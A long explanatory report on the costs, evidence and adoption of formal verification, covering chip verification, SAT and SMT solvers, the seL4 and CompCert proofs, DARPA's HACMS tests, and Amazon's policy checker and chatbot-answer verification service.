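A circuit has a fixed number of memory bits, so it has a finite number of states, whereas a program can often handle inputs of any length. But even 300 bits have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

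Chip makers also have the advantage of a simple world model. They treat every wire as carrying either 0 or 1, and they can build the chip with enough electrical margin to make this true. A grid operator, by contrast, can't change the weather to fit its model. When the margin is too small, a chip can fail even if its logic has been proved correct. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied incorrectly at certain temperatures and voltages because of a fault in the physical layout.

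### Proving a small circuit correct

Equivalence checking establishes that two circuits always give the same output for the same inputs. Suppose an engineer designs a circuit for (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*), which takes three logic gates, and design software replaces it with *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), which takes two. The checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and connects their outputs to a gate that gives 1 only when they differ. It searches for inputs that make this gate give 1. If it proves that none exist, the smaller circuit is a safe replacement.

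The checker could try all eight input combinations of a circuit with three inputs, but a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the checker must reason about formulas instead. Nobody has to write a new specification, because the old version of the circuit serves as one.

Model checking deals with circuits that have memory. Suppose two processors share a memory chip, and a small circuit decides which of them may use it. The circuit stores two bits, *g*₁ and *g*₂, which show who has access, and receives two requests, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Both processors must never have access at once. An engineer tries these rules:

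next *g*₁ = *r*₁ AND NOT *g*₂
next *g*₂ = *r*₂ AND NOT *g*₁

The model checker starts from the state 00, in which neither processor has access, and works out every state that the circuit can reach in one step. If both processors make a request together, the circuit goes to 11, which breaks the requirement. The checker reports this sequence to show the engineer what went wrong. She gives the first processor priority by adding "AND NOT *r*₁" to the second rule. The checker now reaches 10 and 01 from 00, and those states lead to no new ones. Since the list of reachable states is complete and does not contain 11, the requirement always holds. Real model checkers represent huge sets of states with formulas, because there are too many states to list one by one.

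Theorem proving can cover circuits of any size. An adder works through two numbers bit by bit, passing a carry from each position to the next. For each position, an engineer can check from a table of eight cases that

*a* + *b* + carry in = sum bit + 2 × carry out

She then assumes that the adder is correct for *n*-bit numbers and uses this equation to show that it is also correct for *n* + 1 bits. Together with the one-bit case, this proves that adders of every length are correct. The software checks each step, but a person usually has to find the argument. For the Pentium, the argument would be that *p/d* stays within its limits after every step, and the proof would have failed at the five bad entries.

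### What Intel and AMD did next

AMD, Intel's smaller rival, turned to theorem proving almost at once. J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, who had developed the theorem prover ACL2, worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to prove that the K5 processor's division method was correct before the chip went on sale. David Russinoff later verified arithmetic for the Athlon processor and found design errors that extensive testing had missed.

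Intel combined theorem proving with symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers and so covers many cases at once. Bob Bentley of Intel reported in 2001 that formal verification had found more than 100 of the nearly 8,000 logic errors discovered in the Pentium 4 before manufacture. That was only about 1%, but his team believed that other methods would have missed around 20 of the errors formal verification found, including two in floating-point arithmetic.

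Intel went further with the Core i7 of 2008. According to Roope Kaivola and colleagues, the company made formal verification the main method for checking the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and dropped conventional coverage-driven testing there. The project took about twenty person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that comes to about $6 million, a little over 1% of what the recall had cost.

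### How common it is today

The Wilson Research Group surveys chip engineers every two years for Siemens, which sells verification software. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reported that in 2022 engineers used formal property checking, which tests a design against requirements they have written, on 35% of projects for fixed chips. They used automatic formal checks, which look for common faults such as deadlock, on 32%. Siemens' *Part 9*, an instalment of its commentary on the survey, put growth since 2012 at 4.2% a year for property checking and 6% for automatic checks, which implies 2012 shares of about 23% and 18%.

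Use of formal verification seems to be rising steadily, but estimates of the growth rate vary considerably between surveys. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* gives 6.7% and 13.2%, while Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* quotes 5.8% and 8.7% from the 2024 survey. Use is also higher for large designs, with about half of projects with more than 10 million gates using property checking.

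Even a written requirement does not always lead to a proof. Almost 70% of projects in the 2022 survey used assertions, precise statements of what a circuit must do, but Axiomise notes that only half of those projects also used formal verification. The rest only checked for violations during simulation, although they had already done much of the work a proof requires.

Most projects still don't get a chip fit for production at the first attempt. In surveys from 2010 to 2020, between 30% and 33% succeeded, apart from 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, published on Siemens' training website. The share fell to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, and then to 5% in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

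Part of this fall may come from changes in the survey. It began recruiting people differently in 2024, so its results are not directly comparable with those from earlier years, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, so that change can't explain the latest drop. But an especially large number of the 320 chip engineers in Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Some large chip makers also plan for as many as four respins, a Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, so a faulty first chip is not always unexpected.

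Logic errors remain the leading cause of respins, but engineers also blame analogue circuits, power and timing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail even though every block is correct and every formal property passes, because hardware, firmware and real workloads interact in ways nobody specified. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI raise the same problem, and the chip industry still faces it after thirty years of using formal proof.

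Even with better tools, verification is still expensive overall. It takes about half of project time, and between 2007 and 2020 the number of verification engineers on a typical project grew by 6.8% a year, compared with about 3% for design engineers. Chip makers used the tools to attempt more complicated chips. Developers of guaranteed-safe AI could do the same, in which case lower proof costs would not make their products cheaper.

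### How the solvers work

The reasoning inside the tools did come to require much less computation. Equivalence checkers and many model checkers rely on a solver for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables, a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist.

The solver first turns the formula into a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Take these three:

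- NOT *a* OR *b*
- NOT *a* OR *c*
- NOT *b* OR NOT *c*

The solver guesses that *a* is true. The first two clauses then force *b* and *c* to be true, which violates the last clause. So *a* must be false, and the solver adds this to the list as a new clause. In a formula with thousands of variables, a contradiction may depend on only three of the guesses so far. The solver then adds a clause ruling out those three together, so it doesn't have to try any other combination that contains them.

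Logicians developed the guessing and forcing around 1960. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah at the University of Michigan introduced this kind of learning in their solver GRASP, presented at a chip-design conference in 1996. Five years later a team at Princeton presented Chaff, which was ten to a hundred times as fast as its rivals on difficult problems, mostly because it spent less time on bookkeeping. By then Armin Biere, Edmund Clarke and colleagues had shown how to use SAT for model checking. They copied a circuit once for each time step and checked whether anything could go wrong within, say, 50 steps. Any improvement in the solvers then helped chip makers directly.

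SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the method to numbers, arrays and other things that programs use. Suppose a program checks that *i* is less than *n*, then reads position *i* + 1 of a list whose positions run from 0 to *n* − 1. An SMT solver can search for values that make the program read past the end of the list, and will find *i* = *n* − 1. A SAT solver handles the logical structure while specialised procedures handle the arithmetic. When the arithmetic is impossible, these procedures return a new clause, and the SAT solver learns from it as usual.

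### Did chip makers pay for the progress?

Chip makers created much of the demand. GRASP and Chaff came out of research on chip design, and chip companies supplied hard problems, bought the finished tools and hired the researchers. The market was large enough for Cadence, which sells chip-design software, to pay about $170 million in 2014 for Jasper, a specialist in formal verification.

But university researchers wrote most of the solvers that changed the field. Regular competitions since 2002 have let researchers compare their programs on the same problems and copy whatever works. Many of those problems came from chip verification, so people who had never worked for chip makers also worked on what chip makers needed. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider later ran old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed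 at least as much to solvers' progress as faster hardware.

The idea of learning from contradictions would probably have emerged without demand from the chip industry. Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag developed a similar technique at about the same time, through research on constraint problems in AI. Nobody has separated the causes of progress in solvers as carefully as Kavlak and colleagues did for solar modules, but chip demand probably sped up that progress by some years rather than making it possible.

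The chip industry contributed less to SMT. In the 1970s, Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen worked out how to combine procedures for reasoning about different kinds of data, to verify programs. Microsoft later paid for Z3, one of the most widely used SMT solvers, largely to find faults in software.

### What software companies took from chips

Some tools moved from chips to software almost unchanged. Clarke and Daniel Kroening's CBMC applies the step-by-step copying used on circuits to C programs, and one of its early uses was to compare a C program with a chip design. Microsoft used model checking to test whether the drivers that connect Windows to printers and other devices followed its rules. Cloud companies later used SMT solvers to check access rules.

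Most software companies that used these engines wanted to find bugs, though, rather than prove there were none. Microsoft's SAGE used a solver to find input files that would send a program down an untested path. It found roughly a third of the bugs that this kind of automated file testing uncovered in Windows 7. SAGE didn't need a specification of what Windows should do, because it looked for crashes, which are bugs under any specification.

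A software company that wanted the sort of proof AMD had for its division could download a solver for free. It would still have had to write down exactly what its program should do, and revise that description whenever the product changed. If it skipped the proof and a customer found a bug, it could usually send out an update.

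## seL4 and CompCert: what proven software cost, and who bought it

In 2009, researchers in Sydney finished proving that the code of seL4 did exactly what they had specified in writing, a kind of work most software companies avoided. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems, because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs.

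Xavier Leroy at Inria, the French computing research institute, did something similar for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. Both projects relied on public research money.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should achieve, an executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code implements them. The team proved that each lower level does only what the level above allows. For example, the specification lets the kernel deliver a program's message over a channel only if the program holds a permission for that channel, and the proof must show that the C code obeys this rule in every state the kernel can reach.

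Most of the difficulty lay in finding invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request. For example, one invariant might be that every reference to a running program leads to a running program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the two steps. The second step exposed 144 defects in the C code, compared with 16 found through earlier use.

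Later proofs show that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. A further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The proofs still assume that the hardware works and that some of the kernel's code is correct, including the start-up code, the hand-written assembly and the code that manages the processor's caches. They cover only one processor core and don't rule out timing leaks, in which a program works out a secret from how long an operation takes.

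These assumptions have caused problems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that let a sufficiently privileged program crash the system on older 32-bit Arm processors. The flaw affected every earlier version, including the proven ones, because the proof assumed that the cache operations worked correctly. A later release fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported, all in code that the proofs do not cover, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI would expect faults to turn up in the assumptions rather than in the proof.

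### What the proof cost

In a May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA said verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The breakdown below uses the seL4 team's own figures.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools, libraries and methods | 9 |
| Specifications, and proof that the C code meets them | 11.5 |
| Proof for a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |
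| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

The rows below the first add up to 27, which is probably where ARIA's figure comes from. The 9,300 lines match the 2009 version of the kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof assumes that the assembly code is correct.

The total is fair but a poor guide to the cost of the next kernel, because a third of it went into tools that other projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar new kernel would need about six person-years for the correctness proof and two for the kernel itself. They put the combined cost at $127 per line, down from $362. This 65% drop should be treated cautiously as a learning rate, because it comes mainly from tools and research that the first project had already paid for, and a third kernel would not get the same saving again. The forecast also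 comes from the people who did the original work, and a new team would probably need longer.

Conventional high-assurance software costs more than seL4 did. Companies that sell security products to governments often have them certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme with seven levels. By an industry rule of thumb, software at the sixth level costs $1,000 per line. Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 team's research group, calculated that a kernel of seL4's size would cost about $8.7 million at that rate. seL4 also has a formal link between its design and its code, which even the seventh level does not require. The comparison slightly favors seL4, though, because the seL4 figure covers only development and proof, and a buyer who needs a certificate would have to pay extra for one.

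Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars. So seL4 could be cheaper than the most expensive assurance on the market and still cost far too much for companies that didn't need assurance.

The first proof reduced the work needed for later proofs about the same kernel. It showed that the code obeyed the specification, so the team could then prove security properties about the specification alone. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took about seven person-months, roughly a tenth of what the team thought it would have taken on the C code directly.

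### Larger programs and later changes

Cost per line is a misleading measure if large programs cost more per line than small ones. Daniel Matichuk and other members of the seL4 team examined this in 2015, using four parts of the seL4 proof and two unrelated projects. In each, proof length grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in the statement to be proved. The team had also found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, and that code size grows in proportion to specification size. Together, the three results imply that a program twice as large would take about four times as much work to verify.

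The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of code. If effort grew with the square of program size, a program ten times as large would take 1,100 person-years. If engineers could instead divide it into ten independent parts, each the size of seL4, the total would be 110.

The pattern is only a rough guide. Its strength varied widely between projects, and it was much weaker until the researchers removed irrelevant definitions from the statements. A wider study of about 200 collections of proofs found it in only about 50, though proofs about software fitted it best. The cost of a long proof may also matter less now that AI agents can write one. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging software Signal.

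Dividing a system into parts makes it easier to verify only if the parts can be understood separately. A microkernel's parts depend heavily on each other, so seL4 itself could not benefit much. But the kernel can isolate the programs that run on it, which makes them easier to verify one at a time. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, takes advantage of this. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify them (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). A second-year student wrote its driver for one network device in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. A power grid may be harder to divide, since a fault on one line changes the flow on many others.

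A proof also needs repair whenever the code changes. Klein and colleagues describe several changes to the kernel, and the effort of re-proving it depended little on how much code changed.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to write it | Effort to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
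| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The reply permission required a lot of proof work because the kernel had to create and delete it in the middle of other operations. This broke invariants that much of the proof relied on, and the repair took 17% of the original effort.

Customers can wait years for a proven version of a new feature. In 2018, researchers published the design of a real-time version of seL4, which lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor without missing deadlines. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the original proof, announced in June 2026 that it had proved this version correct, but only for RISC-V processors. The proof for 64-bit Arm processors is still in progress. A company selling an unproven kernel could have shipped the same feature eight years earlier. AI developers replace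 their models far more often than seL4 gains a major feature, so a guarantee that arrives years after the model would be of little use to them.

### A drone and a helicopter under attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to test whether proven software could survive real attackers. The existence of seL4 and CompCert helped persuade the agency to fund the programme. Researchers developed their methods on a vehicle with an open design, such as a small quadcopter, and engineers with access to a restricted counterpart then applied the methods to it. The quadcopter's counterpart was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

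A team of professional hackers first attacked the unmodified vehicles for six weeks, with full access to the documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in all of them. On the quadcopter, they could cut off the operator in mid-flight, crash the operator's computer and take control themselves (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the software would ignore any message that was badly formed or from an unauthorised sender. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but lacked a few of the original's functions, including some navigation. The hackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

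The second phase was more realistic, because few companies can afford to replace all their software. The researchers used seL4 to divide the mission computer in two. One half ran the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other ran ordinary Linux and a camera program. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux half. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not reach anything that kept it in the air. The Little Bird also flew with the new software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

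By the end of the programme, the Little Bird also had a verified monitor to keep it within a permitted area. In a final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a dishonest mechanic nor a camera infected before delivery could make the helicopter leave that area. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to "steal this drone", and none succeeded.

These results are impressive, but the rules excluded several kinds of attack, including tampering with the hardware. The proofs also did not cover radio jamming, which can stop an operator's messages from arriving. Six weeks without a break-in is only a test result, and a better team might have done better. Most of the 80,000 lines had a weaker guarantee than seL4's, because a program without memory errors can still fly the aircraft incorrectly. ARIA nevertheless cites HACMS as its main evidence that formal methods can protect working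 vehicles.

### Who uses seL4

DARPA hoped that HACMS would create customers as well as tools. In the plan Fisher and colleagues describe, military buyers would demand proofs of correctness, contractors would learn to supply them, and the same companies would then make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. This is almost exactly the beachhead-market argument, with the armed forces as the first customer.

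Heiser reports that national security systems now use seL4. Many of the products are secret, so it is hard to know whether any of those contracts required a proof. Most of the civilian sales that companies have made public did not result from such a requirement.

seL4 has probably reached the most people through Chinese electric cars. NIO first used it in the ONVO L60, a family car launched in 2024. NIO's slides show that two of the four parts of its operating system, SkyOS, are based on seL4: a real-time system for safety-critical functions, and a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one computer. By September 2025, SkyOS was in cars from all three of NIO's brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025).

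NIO wanted safety and reliability, but also wanted to stop depending on suppliers. KrASIA's *Leaving our fate in the hands of suppliers is terrifying* describes the company's frustration over a fault it believed it could have fixed in two days if it had owned the code. An open-source kernel with a good safety record suited this purpose with or without a proof.

NIO may not have used a proven version of seL4 at first. Proofcraft calls the real-time version indispensable for uses such as cars, but that version had no correctness proof on any processor until June 2026. If the L60 ran it in 2024, NIO was selling cars with an unproven kernel. The company would still have benefited, because the real-time version shares much of its design and code with the proven one.

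MEP, which makes voice systems for air traffic and maritime controllers, chose seL4 to keep its equipment running around the clock, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. MEP values the separation between functions, which the proof supports, but nothing in that account suggests that a regulator asked for the proof. By contrast, Neutrality, a Swiss start-up developing a cloud platform called Atoll, promises customers a mathematical proof that other users of the same machine cannot reach their data, which is what distinguishes Atoll from other secure cloud services.

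None of these companies has to pay for the original proof, because the team made the kernel and its proofs open source in 2014. Governments pay for most of the new proofs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which Proofcraft completed in August 2026. DARPA is funding the Arm proof of the real-time version, and Germany's Cyberagentur is funding work on running seL4 on several cores, which Neutrality also needs. Installing seL4 in another 100,000 cars does not automatically add to these budgets.

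The companies do spend money on making seL4 usable. NIO had to build its own services for memory, files, networking and devices, and complained of a shortage of developers with microkernel experience. Heiser concedes that most successful users either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of his university. So companies could copy the kernel for free, but expertise in using it spread only as fast as they could recruit people who had it. Ready-made systems such as LionsOS and Kry10's commercial operating system should make seL4 easier to use.

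### One proof for every program

CompCert's proof concerns a tool instead of a product. For any program S that a customer gives it, the theorem is roughly:

if CompCert translates S into machine code C, then C does only what S allows

This holds as long as S avoids operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. CompCert translates a program in more than ten passes, each with its own proof. One pass might replace multiplication by eight with a shift of three binary places, which is faster. Leroy proved once that such a replacement is safe for every program, so customers don't need a new compiler proof for new software.

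ARIA says CompCert took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues give three person-years and 42,000 lines, including the code. The smaller figures probably describe an earlier version, since the project later verified parts that the first proof had left out. By either estimate, CompCert took less work than seL4. The requirement that a compiler preserve a program's meaning is much easier to state than everything a kernel should do, and Leroy could divide the proof into smaller ones because the compiler works in separate passes.

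The cost of CompCert's proof is the shared cost *F* in the first section's formula, *F*/*n* + *m*. If six person-years cost $1.8 million, each of a thousand customer programs would have a $1,800 share, and the extra cost of each program, *m*, would be close to zero for the compiler's part of the guarantee. A proof about one helicopter's flight controller can cover every copy of that controller, but a different controller needs its own proof. seL4 lies between these two cases. The team made it general so that one proof could serve many systems, but each customer still has to set the permissions correctly and build the services on top.

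Independent tests support CompCert's guarantee. John Regehr and his colleagues used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, then checked whether compilers translated them correctly. By 2011 they had found 325 bugs in various compilers. The few in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. They found none in its verified middle part after six years of processor time, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part.

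CompCert's buyers have a more direct reason to pay for the proof than most of seL4's users. The standard free compiler, gcc, produces faster code, so few companies would buy CompCert without its guarantee. Makers of flight software have often switched off a compiler's optimisations so that engineers could match the machine code to the original program by hand. CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as gcc's unoptimised code and only 12% slower than gcc's code at a common optimised setting. A proven compiler can therefore let these customers recover most of the speed they gave up for safety. The German company AbsInt sells commercial licences, and the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen has used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power stations.

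The customer still has to make sure the original program is right, because if a flight controller's source code is faulty, CompCert's translation will have the same faults.

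## Amazon's automated reasoning: from access rules to chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies, and each customer writes rules for who may use what. A mistake in the rules can expose private files to the internet. Amazon built a tool called Zelkova to find such mistakes with SMT solvers, the kind of program Microsoft had used to find faults in software. In 2025 Amazon released a service that uses solvers to check chatbots' answers.

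### Checking who can read a file

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain Zelkova with a university course that keeps its exam and the answers in one folder. The lecturer writes two rules:

- Anyone may read any file in the folder.
- Students may not read the answers.

AWS grants a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it. Zelkova therefore turns the policy into this formula:

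allowed = (file is in the folder) AND NOT (reader is a student AND file is the answers)

Zelkova checks whether an outsider can read the answers by using the solver to search for a request that makes the formula true, where the file is the answers and the reader has no connection to the course. Any outsider's request does, because the second rule blocks only students. The lecturer has accidentally let everyone except the class read the answers, and a student could presumably read them too by logging out.

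A better policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Now the solver proves that no outsider's request can succeed.

Zelkova can also compare two policies by looking for a request that one allows and the other forbids. A customer can therefore write a requirement as another policy, in a language she already uses.

Customers still have to know what to require, and few have experience of writing formal requirements. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that a later product, Access Analyzer, works out who has access and then asks the customer whether she intended it. It would tell the lecturer that anyone can read the folder. Another feature, Block Public Access, applies a single definition of "public" to every customer's policy, so customers only have to switch it on. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) gives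 the reasoning behind the definition.

### Why each check costs almost nothing

Zelkova was running many millions of times a day when Backes and colleagues described it in 2018. Within five years of its launch, it handled more than a billion solver queries a day, according to Amazon's talk *Zelkova*.

Backes and colleagues found that 99% of queries took less than 160 milliseconds. If a processor core costs five cents an hour, 160 milliseconds costs about 0.0002 cents. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer, but even ten solvers would cost only about 0.002 cents. If Amazon also employs thirty specialists at $300,000 a year each, their salaries add less than 0.003 cents per query when spread over 365 billion queries a year. These are illustrative figures, not Amazon's, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand for a query to cost even a few cents.

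Reusing work across customers explains this better than a learning curve does. Amazon's customers all write their policies in one language, so its engineers had to define that language's meaning only once. Customers also keep asking the same questions, especially whether outsiders have access. Better solvers helped less reliably. One new version could answer some questions that the previous version could not, but it took twice as long on many easy ones, so Amazon added it to its collection of solvers and kept the old one.

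Like the chip makers, Amazon had an unusually easy world model to build. It designed the policy language and runs the software that enforces the policies, so it can find out exactly what a rule will do.

Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group in 2015, makes a version of the niche argument about the company. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, he writes that wider use of the tools makes spending on them easier to justify, and that better tools then attract more users. He also writes that proofs make the cloud more appealing to customers worried about security. So Amazon had a reason to pay for the tools even if nobody bought a proof separately.

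The method also spread beyond Amazon. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the software company Stedi built its own checker to prove that its staff could never reach customers' data. But *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by practitioners who rebuilt a simple version of Zelkova, argues that policy checking probably doesn't need formal guarantees. If this is right, many customers use proofs mainly because Amazon has made them convenient.

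### A verified engine and a new policy language

Zelkova analyses policies, but a separate program, the authorisation engine, decides whether to grant each request. It makes more than a billion of these decisions a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe spending four years replacing the engine with a version they had proved correct.

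They wrote 2,751 lines of working code and about 13,100 lines of specifications, proofs and descriptions of the software libraries the code uses. That is about five lines of supporting material for each line of code, compared with about twenty for the first version of seL4. Specification, proof and coding together took a third of the effort. Another third went into a compiler whose output Amazon's other engineers could read, and the rest went into testing.

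The tests were necessary because nobody had a complete description of what the old engine did. The team ran both engines on real requests and compared their decisions. To keep the proofs simple, they had left milliseconds out of dates and times, and this omission occasionally changed the outcome. The proof couldn't reveal the mistake because the mistake was in the specification. The eighth trial version agreed with the old engine on a quadrillion requests, and Amazon switched to it in 2024 without incident.

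The new engine cut the average response time by 65%, although Cook wrote in the post that it was only 50% faster. Some of the gain came from rewriting the program, which engineers could have done without proofs. But the proofs let them optimise it more boldly, because they could confirm after each change that the engine still behaved correctly. Cook reports a similar benefit in part of Amazon's storage service, where engineers now ship improvements every month or two instead of three or four times a year.

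Amazon also created Cedar, an open-source language in which developers can write access rules for their own applications. Its designers chose its features so that every policy can be translated exactly into logic, and according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a solver can in principle always answer the resulting logical question. In the designers' own tests, Cedar was far faster than two rival languages (*Cedar*, 2024). The assurance is weaker than for the authorisation engine, because the team proved properties of a mathematical model of Cedar and used only random tests to check that the working code behaved like the model.

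### Turning a leave policy into logic

Automated Reasoning checks, the chatbot service, is part of Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running language models. Amazon previewed it in December 2024 and made it generally available in August 2025. Amazon aims it at companies in fields such as finance and healthcare, where a chatbot that misstates the rules can cause legal trouble. An early project with the consultancy PwC uses it to check AI-written plans for responding to power cuts (AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025)).

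An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service works. Suppose a staff handbook says that employees need at least a year of service to take parental leave and must submit form HR-101. A language model reads the handbook in sections, defines variables and writes rules such as:

eligible = (months of service ≥ 12) AND (form submitted)

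The service combines the rules from all the sections and checks them for contradictions. The employer can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on sample questions.

Suppose a chatbot tells an employee, "You qualify because you've worked here for two years." Three language models separately translate this into a premise, that months of service equal 24, and a conclusion, that the employee is eligible. A solver then checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous unless all three agree.

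The solver then looks for a case where the rules and the premise hold but the conclusion is false. It finds one, an employee with 24 months of service who has not submitted the form. It also finds a case where the conclusion is true. The service returns both cases, which the chatbot can use to add the missing condition.

| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You qualify because you've worked here for two years." | Satisfiable | It depends on the form |
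| "You qualify because you've worked here for two years and submitted HR-101." | Valid | No counterexample exists |
| "You qualify even though you've worked here for only three months." | Invalid | The rules require twelve months |

A solver can find possibilities that a language model misses. In another example from An and colleagues, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park. With the full 40% discount, the ticket costs $35.75 including tax and a fee. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted a chatbot's answer that the visitor could not afford it. The solver found a cheaper way to pay, using credits that the park sells at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. This cuts the discount to 25%, but $15 of credits brings the total down to about $35.34.

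### What "99% accuracy" means

At the general release, Amazon promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). It was still advertising 99% accuracy in June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026).

In the published test, An and colleagues took questions and answers about 59 documents and altered some of the answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim, giving 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones. They ran each answer through the service three times, for 1,689 decisions in all, and the service approved a faulty answer ten times. They define "soundness" as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which comes to 99.4%, though a checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure.

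The service approved only 15% of the correct answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions it got right, was 42%.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% |
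| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 86.3% | 21.1% |

An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that companies with thousands of chatbot conversations a day want to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. A company can send a rejected answer to a member of staff or have the chatbot revise it. In a trial with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, but the approvals came from the service being tested.

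A bank might accept all this if it could fully trust the approvals, but ten of the 179 in the test (about one in 18) were wrong. A third of the answers tested were faulty, so the share of wrong approvals would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

The solver may also deserve less credit than Amazon's advertising suggests. With a single translation, the service struck much the same balance as three language models that judged the answers without a solver. Wrong approvals later fell from 27 to ten, mostly because three translations had to agree. The solver can also identify the rules behind a verdict for a person or another program to check, an advantage the table doesn't show.

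All these results come from Amazon. The company has not released its altered questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and nobody seems to have published an independent one. An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make.

### The weak link is translation

In its preview announcement, Amazon said its tools were "not guessing or predicting accuracy" (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024)). This is true of the solver, which works as reliably on leave policies as on access rules. But an access policy is already in a formal language, whereas a language model has to translate the handbook and every answer into one, and it can get either translation wrong.

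Ryanair's refund policy shows how this happens. An early passage says passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and a later one makes an exception for people the airline refused to let board. The language model turned these into two separate rules, without making the second an exception to the first. When someone asked about being denied boarding, the rules contradicted each other, and the service reported the conflict. A person then had to correct the rules.

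The solver could not have detected every problem in that document. The policy says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether they lose it if they take the flight anyway. A language model could produce consistent rules from either reading, and only the airline knows which one it meant.

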